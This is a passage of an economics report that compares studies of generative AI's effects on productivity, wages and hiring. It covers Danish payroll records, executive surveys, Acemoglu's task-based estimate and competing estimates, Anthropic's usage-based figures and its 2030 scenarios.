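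Even useful extra work can be delayed while it waits for a colleague, as extra code was when reviewers were overloaded. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that saved time may not raise output unless employers change how work is organized. They found that users were more likely to take on additional work where employers encouraged chatbots.

If output does rise, the employer may keep most of the gain. In a perfectly competitive labor market, a worker who became 2.8% more productive through their own efforts would earn 2.8% more, since another firm would otherwise hire them away. Real labor markets are less competitive, and Humlum and Vestergaard cite estimates that workers receive 5% to 15% of their firm's productivity gains as higher pay. They also cite a Swedish estimate of 26% for gains specific to one worker. Workers who use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge cannot easily ask for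 a raise, and some workers may accept the same pay because their job has become easier.

These rates limit what the study can show about productivity. If every saved minute produced something valuable and 5% to 26% of the 2.8% gain reached pay, earnings would rise by 0.1% to 0.7%, and the data can't exclude effects of up to 1%. The revision excludes only effects above 2%. If a tenth of the gain reaches pay, a 20% productivity gain would raise earnings by 2%, so the revision can't exclude it.

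The evidence that users gained little comes mainly from their own estimates of time saved, and such estimates proved unreliable in METR's trial. The payroll records are good evidence that chatbots hadn't noticeably changed users' pay or hours, which counts against claims that AI was already upending these occupations.

### What changed in the 2026 revision

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
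| Payroll records end | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Average time users said they saved | 2.8% of hours | 3.0% of hours |
| Effects on pay and hours that the data exclude | Above 1% | Above 2% |
| Comparison group for users | All non-users | Non-users whose employers didn't encourage chatbots |

The wider margin probably reflects the narrower comparison group and separate estimates for each year, since the estimated effects are still centered on zero. The same is true for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use. The type of pay bargaining makes no visible difference, since earnings didn't change for teachers, most of whom have centrally negotiated pay, or for software developers, who negotiate with their own employer.

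The main new finding is that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have recently changed occupation. By December 2024, these moves had raised users' hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The moves were most common into IT support and, to a lesser extent, clerical work. Users who switched went to better-paid occupations on average, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

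That last figure may partly reflect the raise people often get when they change jobs, with or without AI, because the comparison group includes everyone who stayed put. It is also unclear whether chatbots helped people move. The survey recorded who had used a chatbot by late 2024, so some may have changed jobs first and then turned to a chatbot because they were new. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge both explanations. There were too few switchers to raise average earnings among users.

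The revision also puts more emphasis on how work is reorganized. About 17% of users whose employers had promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools, compared with 8% of users whose employers had done nothing to promote them. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content or ideas, 35% involved overseeing AI output, and 26% involved fitting AI into existing work, which looks more like an investment than extra output.

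The 2025 version had already reported new tasks, so the revision mostly changes the interpretation. The earlier version concluded that any account of transformational change had to contend with "untouched" labor market outcomes. The revision argues that the lack of measurable effects "is not evidence that nothing is happening" and that work changes well before pay or hours do. In a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum says that people who look only at headline employment and wage numbers "will miss the transformation already underway".

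The evidence supports part of this. Many people's tasks had changed, but the claim that those changes will later raise output or pay is a prediction, and the researchers call it an open question. People who cite the study as evidence that transformative AI is far off are relying on the 2025 interpretation. The 2026 interpretation doesn't imply that transformative AI is close.

### What the records leave out

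Payroll records cover earnings and hours but don't measure output. If ten accountants handle 3% more clients in the same hours for the same pay, their labor productivity rises by 3% but their payroll records don't change. The firm may keep the gain as profit or pass it on to clients through lower prices. Company accounts would help detect such gains, but the study's financial data on firms ended in 2022. Estimating national productivity gains from saved hours requires further assumptions, which economists dispute.

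The study also covers an earlier kind of AI. The latest survey round was in November and December 2024, when about 80% of chatbot users used ChatGPT and few people had access to capable agents. Humlum and Vestergaard assume in their model that AI affects output only when a worker actively uses it, "reflecting current technology that depends on direct human prompting". An agent that works through a queue of invoices overnight doesn't fit that assumption. The finding of little change by 2024 is therefore weak evidence about workplaces in December 2026.

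### Newer Danish records show less hiring

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, follows firms for almost a year longer. It combines a survey of firms' technology use with monthly wage payments to track the firms that first used AI in 2023. Because these firms were already larger than others, the study compares each firm's employment with the path it was already on, then tests whether AI adopters fell further behind their paths than non-adopters did.

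Employment at Danish firms that adopted AI was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below in late 2025, compared with similar firms that didn't adopt it. For example, an adopter on course to have 55 employees might have had 49 by late 2025, while a similar firm without AI had 55. The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees. These firms hired fewer people but didn't lay off more. Their hiring was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7% below trend in others. Wages stayed on trend.

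Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and ruled out effects above 2%. They also found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 was falling in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster where employers encouraged chatbots. Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. The central bank's researchers used an official survey in which firms reported their own AI use, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots. Timing probably matters too, because nearly half of the 11% gap opened more than two years after adoption, which is after Humlum and Vestergaard's records end.

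Neither study could assign AI to firms at random. A small firm that expected to hire less might have adopted AI for that reason, in which case AI didn't cause the slowdown in hiring. Bonin and colleagues also find the effects too small to show up in economy-wide employment. They attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries to firms' adoption of AI.

Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) quotes the central bank governor Signe Krogstrup as saying that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark". She thought that people who would otherwise have joined these firms had found work elsewhere, and called the longer-term effect highly uncertain.

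Slower hiring would suggest higher productivity if the firms produced as much as they would have with more staff. If their sales also fell behind, it could mean that they were doing badly. Payroll records can't distinguish between the two.

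## What six thousand executives report about AI at their firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about how AI had affected their companies. Unlike payroll records, executives' reports can take account of sales as well as headcount. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%, but executives expected AI to add 1.4% over the next three years.

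### How the researchers reached executives

Each of the four countries already had a regular panel of business respondents, and the researchers added the same AI questions to all of them between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed's US panel yields about 1,000 responses a month and the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel about 2,500. Around 2,500 firms answered in Germany, where the central bank draws its sample from the business register. Macquarie University's Australian panel contributed 602.

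In the US and the UK, survey staff phone companies to confirm a person's job before adding them to the panel, and they don't pay respondents. Paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors, as many as 80% of respondents by one estimate the researchers cite. About two thirds of the British respondents are finance directors.

The panels have a decent record. Over ten years, the sales and employment growth that the US and UK firms reported has tracked the national figures. Yotzov and colleagues also compared executives' one-year forecasts with what happened and call the forecasts accurate. The slopes they report are just under 0.5, so a firm that forecast ten points more sales growth than another went on to grow about five points faster on average. The forecasts are therefore informative but exaggerated. This check covers a firm's total sales, and nobody can check in the same way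 how much of those sales an executive should credit to AI.

### "The firm uses AI" and "AI does much of the work"

The adoption question asked which AI technologies the business currently used. A firm counted as a user if it ticked any option, including text generation with language models, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Text generation was the most common answer, but only 41% of firms ticked it. The 69% counted as users would include a warehouse that has robots but no chatbot, or a company where one person in marketing uses an image generator.

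Weighting firms by employment, which the researchers did in every country except Australia, also raises the 69% figure, because larger firms use AI more. A company with 1,000 employees counts as much as a hundred companies with ten, so the 69% is closer to the share of workers whose employer uses some AI than to the share of companies that do. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey, which Yotzov and colleagues cite, found that 18% of American businesses used AI in December 2025, compared with 78% in the Atlanta Fed's panel.

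Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their adoption question doesn't measure how intensively firms use AI. Their best evidence on intensity is how much the executives use it themselves. About 28% didn't use AI at all in a typical week, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. Counting these bands as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours gives an average of about 1.5 hours a week. Use is growing quickly, with the British average rising from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

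In a separate survey by the same researchers, American employees reported using AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Doubling their output during those hours would raise their output for the whole week by only 4.5%.

Spending was low too. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 American finance executives at about the same time, through a panel that the Atlanta and Richmond Feds run with Duke University. More than half of the companies had invested in AI in 2025, but the median amount was $2,000 for the year. The median company had 118 employees, so that is roughly $17 per employee. By April 2026, the software company that set out to double its output was paying $856 a month per developer for Claude Code.

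Carollo and colleagues likewise judge that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. In November, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that AI use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

Hours of use are a poor measure of how heavily a firm uses AI once it has agents. A company could give agents much of its paperwork while its executives still reported using AI for an hour or two a week, so later surveys will need to measure the share of a firm's tasks that AI does.

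### What an executive can know about productivity

Executives reported how adopting AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years, choosing between no impact, a gain or loss of less than 5%, and a gain or loss of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted the smaller effects as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%. If 11% of firms reported a small gain and the rest reported no impact, the average would be 0.275%, which is close to the actual result.

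An executive knows the company's sales and headcount, whether it bought AI software and whether it left vacancies open, but nobody there can observe how much it would have sold without AI. Suppose sales per employee rose by 4% over three years in which the firm also gained a large customer, closed a weak branch and replaced its ordering system. If AI contributed half a percentage point of that rise, the accounts wouldn't show it, and the executive would naturally report "no impact".

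Many small gains could be missed this way. If every firm that reported no impact had gained 0.5%, the true average would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%. The top answer also has no upper limit, so a firm that gained 30% counts as 7.5%. Both features make the average too low. For most firms the error can't be very large, though, because a finance director would probably notice a gain of 10%.

Sales per employee can also understate or exaggerate the effect of AI. An accountant who uses AI to finish the monthly report sooner and more accurately may not change sales. A firm that uses AI to win customers from a competitor will sell more per employee, although the two firms together sell no more than before. The panels also leave out companies that don't exist yet, some of which may be among the heaviest users of AI.

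### Finance executives who reported larger gains

Baslandze and colleagues got a higher figure. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and the average answer was 1.8% for 2025 alone. Respondents expected 3.0% for 2026.

A second estimate of the gain comes from separate questions about how AI had changed revenue and employment. The difference between the two answers is the implied change in revenue per worker. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 3% and reduced its staff by 1%, for example, the implied gain is about 4%. By this method, the average gain was only 0.6% for 2025, with 1.8% expected for 2026.

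The implied gain for 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and around 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Among firms that had invested in AI, it ranged from 0.8% to 1.5% by sector. The most common reasons companies gave for not investing were that the technology was too immature (42%), that their workforce wasn't trained to use it (36%) and that they worried about privacy (36%).

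The same executives therefore reported a gain three times as large when asked about output as when asked about revenue and staff. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags because better work takes time to turn into sales, and that some improvements in quality never appear in revenue. They point out that in every sector, the output gain executives reported for 2025 is about equal to the revenue gain those executives expected for 2026. That fits a one-year delay, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same respondents, so it can't confirm their account of 2025.

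The direct answers may instead be too high, as the developers' own estimates were in METR's 2025 trial. An executive who hears from staff that reports now take half the time may well overestimate the gain in output per worker. The revenue-based answer is better grounded, although it also depends on a guess about what would have happened without AI.

The revenue figure is also an imperfect measure of productivity, because a firm can raise revenue by charging more. Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% of the implied gain to extra capital per worker. The rest is revenue-based TFP, which could reflect higher prices as well as greater efficiency. The gains were most closely associated with investing in AI to improve products or reach customers more effectively, and some of those customers may have come from competitors.

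### Why the two surveys differ

| Source | What executives estimated | Gain so far | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | Sales volume per employee | 0.29% over three years | 1.4% over the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues, US | Output per worker | 1.8% in 2025 | 3.0% in 2026 |
| Baslandze and colleagues, US | Revenue and employment, asked separately | 0.6% in 2025 | 1.8% in 2026 |

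Timing can't explain the gap, because both sets of answers date from the same winter. Nationality doesn't explain it either, since the American executives in the four-country survey reported a past gain no larger than the average.

Wording probably explains most of the difference, because changing the question cut the estimate by two thirds within a single group of respondents. The handling of uncertain answers may also matter. Baslandze and colleagues dropped "not sure" answers from their averages. Yotzov and colleagues offered five answers, none of them "not sure", so an uncertain executive may have chosen "no impact", which counts as zero.

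The composition of the sample seems to matter less. Baslandze and colleagues added members of a finance executives' association, Nasdaq companies and Duke alumni to their regular panel, and these respondents might be unusually keen on AI. But adjusting the sample to match American firms by size and industry only lowers the direct estimate from 1.8% to 1.7%.

The two sales-based estimates still differ, at 0.6% in one year and 0.29% over three. Both are below 1% and come from broad answer bands that the researchers converted into numbers, so the difference between them shouldn't be given much weight.

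### What companies tell investors

According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), firms increasingly refer to AI when discussing productivity improvements on earnings calls, even though its effects aren't clear in aggregate data. On these calls, managers of listed companies present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions.

This is compatible with nine in ten executives reporting no effect. Listed companies are mostly large, and large firms use AI more. Managers can also mention a saving in one department on an earnings call even if it is too small to change sales per employee across the company. They are speaking to people who may buy or sell the company's shares, so they have a reason to bring up AI that they don't have when they fill in a central bank's questionnaire.

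There is some evidence that mentions of AI on earnings calls reflect how much attention it gets more than how much it adds. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity, but that layoffs tied to AI announcements do have one. That link needn't mean that AI replaced anyone's work. If productivity is measured as sales per employee, it rises as soon as people leave and falls back only if sales drop too.

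### Newer figures from Britain

Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year. The Bank of England published newer results from its panel in November 2026, which Heaton (2026) quotes at length in *Half a per cent in three years*. British firms now estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, up from less than 0.3% the previous winter. The Bank calculates that this amounts to between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points of growth a year since early 2024, and concludes that AI has made only a modest difference.

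The Bank attributes most of the recent rise in British productivity growth to firms hiring fewer people, partly because they had kept spare staff when recruitment was difficult in 2022 and 2023. It estimates that new AI activity accounts for just under a fifth of the country's economic growth since the start of 2026, but most of that seems to come from developing and installing AI rather than from firms using it. Its regional staff increasingly hear that companies using AI "proficiently and at sufficient scale" can automate routine administration. This fits the idea that shallow use explains many of the small gains.

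British firms' expectations have risen faster than their results. In early 2025 they expected AI to add 1.5% to productivity over three years, and by the following winter 1.9%. They now expect about 0.9 points a year, or roughly 2.7% over three years. If the 1.9% forecast had come true at an even pace, the reported gain would have grown by around half a point between the last two survey rounds, but it grew by about 0.2 points. Executives may expect most of the benefit later, once their firms have reorganized around AI, but so far they have raised their forecasts without AI beating the earlier ones.

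Even the gains executives expected were modest. Across the four countries, they forecast a 1.4% rise in productivity, made up of 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer employees, or about 1.75 million fewer jobs. British firms that expected to cut jobs thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less. Small Danish firms that adopted AI already seem to be doing this. American employees instead expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

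Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are best placed to predict how AI will affect their own part of the economy. That is reasonable for decisions executives control, such as which software to buy and how many people to hire. But executives have no special knowledge of what AI models will be able to do in 2028, and the researchers warn that extrapolating from the recent past is prone to major errors. The 1.4% is therefore useful evidence about how firms plan to use roughly the AI they know, but weak evidence about when much more capable AI will arrive or what firms would do with it.

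## Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy, and its rivals

To estimate what AI could do for a whole economy over several years, economists usually multiply the share of the economy's work that AI can help with, the share of that work worth doing with AI, and how much AI saves on it. Acemoglu concluded in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.7% in ten years, an estimate he first published in 2024. Two other economists put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%. In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios that use much the same arithmetic, with gains of 0.7% to 13.4% in six years.

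### Hulten's theorem and the working formula

These estimates all start from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task accounts for a share *ω* of GDP and its cost falls by a small percentage *c*, the whole economy's TFP rises by about *ω* × *c*. When several tasks get cheaper, the gains add up:

TFP gain ≈ *ω*₁*c*₁ + *ω*₂*c*₂ + *ω*₃*c*₃ + …

Suppose invoicing accounts for 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The country can then produce the same invoices with 0.2% of GDP less in labor and equipment, so TFP rises by 0.2%. Firms will also respond to the lower cost, perhaps by moving some clerks to other work, but for a small change these responses hardly change the result, because in an efficient economy an hour of work is worth about the same wherever people spend it. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) explains that an activity's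 weight in this calculation depends only on its size, not on how complicated its links to the rest of the economy are.

Nobody knows the saving on each of thousands of tasks, so economists work with averages. The sum then shrinks to two factors, the GDP share of the tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on them. Each factor splits in two again. AI affects a task only if the technology can help with it and a firm finds it worth paying for. And the saving falls only on the labor part of the task's cost. If wages make up 53.5% of the cost, for example, a 27% saving on labor makes the whole task 14.4% cheaper. The working formula is therefore

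TFP gain ≈ exposed share × share profitable to automate × labor-cost saving × labor share.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

An online calculator, the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the inputs that Acemoglu used:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

Acemoglu's estimate comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year. His first version, which used a labor share of 0.57, gave a total of 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned readers not to mistake that total for 0.71 points a year, a rate the post called plausible.

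Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. The exposed share comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated which tasks a language model could speed up significantly. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who calculated that, at current costs, US firms would profit from using AI in only that share of the computer vision tasks it could do. The 27% is the average of a 40% gain in a writing experiment with ChatGPT and a 14% gain in the study of customer support agents. Acemoglu left out the experiment in which programmers wrote an HTTP server 55.8% faster, because the task was too narrowly defined.

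Acemoglu also expects smaller gains in work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, because someone can check objectively whether the result is good. Allowing for this difference cut the first version's estimate from 0.71% to less than 0.55%. The distinction has held up reasonably well. METR's November 2026 update still found fast progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much weaker judgment elsewhere.

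The weaker part of the estimate is that it holds the saving per task at 27% for a decade, although that figure comes from tools of 2023 or earlier. Even if AI could help with every task in the economy and every firm found it worthwhile, a 27% saving on labor would raise TFP by only 14% in ten years (1 × 1 × 0.27 × 0.535), so no choice of the first two inputs can produce transformative growth. The 0.66% is best understood as a forecast, and quite a reasonable one, of what those early assistants would add once firms used them wherever it was profitable. It is little evidence about when much more capable AI will arrive.

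### Why Aghion and Bunel got ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and replaced the inputs with their own reading of the literature:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8% over ten years.

The table changes one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time and leaves the other three as they were.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's estimate with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
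| Exposed share of GDP | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.4% |
| Labor-cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.0% |
| Labor share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.7% |
| All four together | 0.66% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's, one at a time, shows how much each affects his estimate. Their share of tasks exposed to AI triples it, their share of those tasks that are profitable to automate more than doubles it, and their saving per task raises it by about half. The labor share hardly matters, and Aghion and Bunel took theirs from the first version of Acemoglu's paper.

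Aghion and Bunel's exposed share of 60% is also their least supported input. It comes from an IMF working paper by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks. The two task-based studies that Aghion and Bunel cite put the share at 18.5% and 19.9%. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that 60% of tasks account for 60% of GDP. With an exposed share of 20%, their estimate would be 2.3%. But Eloundou and colleagues' own ratings give shares from 20% to about 50%, depending on what one counts as feasible.

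Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. Acemoglu's 23% is based on costs at the time of Svanberg and colleagues' study, and costs fall. Svanberg and colleagues projected that about half of the vision tasks would become worth automating within ten years if computing got 22% cheaper a year, as a 2022 estimate had it, and about 80% if it got 50% cheaper a year. Baily, Byrne and colleagues calculate in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that the price of a given amount of graphics-chip computing fell by 24% a year from 2007 to 2024, and they cite an estimate that better methods also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. But all of the profitability figures come from computer vision, and nobody has shown that language models follow the same pattern.

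The 40% saving comes from adding the HTTP server experiment back in and counting the customer support gain at 25%, the level it reached after a few months. Both averages mix reductions in time with increases in output, but correcting this changes little. Field studies have mostly found gains of 15% to 30%, closer to Acemoglu's figure than to 40%.

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, using the lowest and highest values of every input. The bottom of their range is Acemoglu's estimate. As a check, they compared AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year in Europe with the spread of electricity, and from 1.4% to 2.2% in the US during the computer boom of 1996 to 2007, so a similar wave would add 0.8 to 1.3 points for a while. This assumes that AI will raise productivity as much as electricity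 or computers did, which is a large part of the disagreement.

Other estimates made with this method fall in between. Filippucci, Gal and Schief apply Acemoglu's steps sector by sector and predict 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, with very little in manual work such as farming, according to the abstract quoted in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), a post on a Japanese economics blog. Fruits and Stout report that the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that AI will affect about 10% of US GDP in the short run, with labor-cost savings of 25%. Multiplying those two figures by Acemoglu's labor share gives 1.3%. Fruits and Stout conclude that the forecasts differ more in their assumptions than in their data, and the table supports this.

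### An estimate from conversations with Claude

Experiments cover only a few tasks, whereas Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) drew on a sample of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the person took with it. By its estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

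To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the researchers used a standard list of the tasks in each occupation. Claude estimated what share of their time workers spend on each task (programmers, for example, spend 23% of theirs writing and maintaining code). The researchers weighted each task's gain by that share and by the occupation's share of all wages, and counted the gain as zero for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. Assuming that everyone adopts AI over ten years, they estimated that it would raise labor productivity by 1.8% a year and TFP by about 1.1% a year, roughly 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

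The researchers tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. The estimates matched the true ranking of the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did (a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.50). But Claude tended to overestimate how long work takes, which makes the savings look bigger. The conversations also don't show the time people spend afterwards checking and repairing the result.

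METR identified a further problem in its work on speed and value, which is that people bring Claude the work that suits it. A teacher may save four hours on one curriculum plan that Claude drafts easily, but the calculation applies that saving to every curriculum plan teachers write. The researchers acknowledge that they assume their estimates are good averages for all instances of a task.

Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, compares Anthropic's usage data with Acemoglu's estimate and finds that they agree on the scope of AI, at 18% to 20% of total wages. He traces the gap between the two estimates to the speedup per task, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times in experiments and 9 to 12 times in usage data. But adoption also accounts for a factor of about four, because Acemoglu multiplies by 0.23 to count only the tasks worth automating, while Anthropic's researchers assume that everyone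 uses AI on every task they observed.

Anthropic later cut its estimate of the gain by about half to account for how often Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. When developers called the model from their own software, it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Anthropic had presented the original figure as an exercise based on the models of the time, not a prediction, and expected better models to raise it.

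### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues use the same multiplication, with inputs that can grow from year to year. Their working paper for the Anthropic Institute starts from

TFP gain ≈ labor share × affected share of tasks × share of instances done with AI × gain per instance.

An instance is a single performance of a task, such as one contract review. The gain is in natural logarithms, so 0.30 means about 35% more output for the same cost, 0.45 means 57% more, and 0.80 means 123% more. With a labor share of 0.6, the middle scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032.

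| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share of tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per instance (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises much more than TFP because AI draws in capital as it takes over tasks from workers. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been. Growth of 15% a year would easily count as transformative. Unemployment would also reach nearly 12%, since displaced office workers take time to find other jobs.

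Korinek and colleagues base their starting values on data. By late 2025, work-related use of Claude covered about 14% of the economy's tasks, counting assistance at half weight. They set the share of instances in which AI is used on those tasks at 10%, well below the 18% of US firms that used AI at the time, because those firms used it on few of their tasks. They set the gain per instance at 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and leading firms. This is roughly a quarter of the 1.6 that the Claude conversations implied, a notable discount because Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the paper.

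With these readings, the formula gives a total TFP gain from AI of only 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026. All three scenarios pass through roughly this point by construction, so small gains up to 2026 are compatible with each of them. They diverge afterwards because adoption follows an S-shaped curve that is steeper in the larger scenarios. On the same assumptions, the gain by mid-2027 is about 0.3% in the modest scenario and about 1.5% in the extreme one. Another year or two of data should therefore narrow down which scenarios are plausible.

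The values for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. When the team asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, use and speed, the median answers were close to the substantial scenario, but opinions varied widely. About 30% expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, and 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the economist Ben Moll doubts that growth will reach the more dramatic levels.

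### Adding up the hours workers say they save

A bottom-up estimate starts from the time workers say AI saves them, rather than from ratings of what AI could do. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) report a US survey from November 2024 in which workers' time savings came to about 1.4% of all working hours. They put these savings, together with data on hours and wages, into a standard model of production and estimated a 1.1% rise in productivity for the whole workforce.

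The basic calculation multiplies the share of work hours in which people use AI by the productivity gain in each of those hours. Workers used generative AI in about 4.1% of all work hours in late 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) quotes the researchers' finding that they were 33% more productive in each such hour. The product is about 1.4%.

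That is the total effect up to that point. Growth over a year depends on the increase. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, from February 2026, takes the rise in AI-assisted hours from 4.1% to 5.7% by mid-2025 and multiplies those 1.6 points by gains of 15% to 30% from field studies. The result is 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth in a year. For this to be right, several things must hold:

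- Workers judge their savings correctly. Developers in METR's 2025 trial got even the direction wrong, and Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the published data series, rests on broad answer bands that end at "more than 4 additional hours".
- The saved time goes into work of equal value. The Economist calls its own figure "almost certainly too generous" because people may slack off or produce poor work that others have to fix. Danish chatbot users who reported saving 3% of their hours earned no more for it.
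- AI doesn't change how long other people's work takes. Non-users save nothing by construction, so the survey misses both the teacher who now has to check essays for signs of a chatbot and the clerk whose queue an agent has cleared.
- Hours with AI are about equally productive for everyone. In the St. Louis Fed's analysis of the survey, each additional hour with AI goes with only about ten minutes saved. A 33% gain would mean twenty.
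- The gain per hour doesn't change from one year to the next. If it had risen from 20% to 25% as the models improved, the increase would be 5.7% × 0.25 − 4.1% × 0.20, or 0.6 points, which is above The Economist's range.

Most of these conditions, if they fail, make the estimate too high. The last makes it too low, and it matters more the faster AI improves. The FRED Blog, the St. Louis Fed's data blog, also shows steady upward trends in workers' reported use of AI on the job, the hours they work with it and the time they save.

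One check is to compare industries. In information services, workers used AI in 14.0% of their hours and saved 2.6%, while in leisure and accommodation they used it in 2.3% and saved 0.6%. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that industries with one percentage point more time saved had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32, and the researchers didn't claim that AI was the cause. Their caution was right, since saving 1% of hours can by itself raise output per hour by only about 1%. Industries that were already speeding up for other reasons probably adopted AI sooner.

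A 1.1% rise in labor productivity corresponds to a rise of at least 0.7% in TFP, assuming a labor share of about 0.6. If the workers' reports are accurate, AI had delivered Acemoglu's entire ten-year gain of 0.66% within two years of ChatGPT's release. Either workers greatly overstate the time they save, or much of that time never turns into output, or Acemoglu's estimate is too low. The executives' answers, at 0.29% over three years, favor the first two explanations, though all three may be partly true.

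### Small changes, existing tasks and no faster research

Hulten's theorem is exact only for tiny changes, and its error grows with the size of the saving. Suppose a task makes up 10% of GDP and, as Korinek and colleagues assume, tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5). If the task becomes 27% cheaper, multiplying 0.10 by 0.27 gives a gain of 2.7%, close to the exact 3.0%. If it becomes 80% cheaper, the same multiplication gives 8%, while the exact gain is 12%. The logarithmic formula that Anthropic's researchers use would give 17%. Part of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the Claude estimate therefore comes from the choice of formula.

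Even if the task became free in this example, TFP would rise by only 23%, because the other 90% of the economy would cost as much as before. The same bottleneck appeared when developers wrote far more code but shipped only a little more software. This bottleneck lowers the gain in the extreme scenario to 13.4%, from the 15.5% that the simple formula implies. Economists disagree on the elasticity, and some estimates are above one. In that case people would shift their spending toward the cheap tasks, and the simple formula would underestimate the gain.

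The formula also gives each task a single, fixed saving. Jones and Tonetti object to this because a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The benefit comes in the following years, because machines improve quickly and human labor improves slowly. An estimate that fixes the saving at its level around the time of adoption will miss most of this benefit. The formula also counts only work that already exists, so it leaves out new products, although not everything new is a gain. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, lists among Acemoglu's points that some of the tasks AI creates, which could include more manipulative advertising, may have negative social value.

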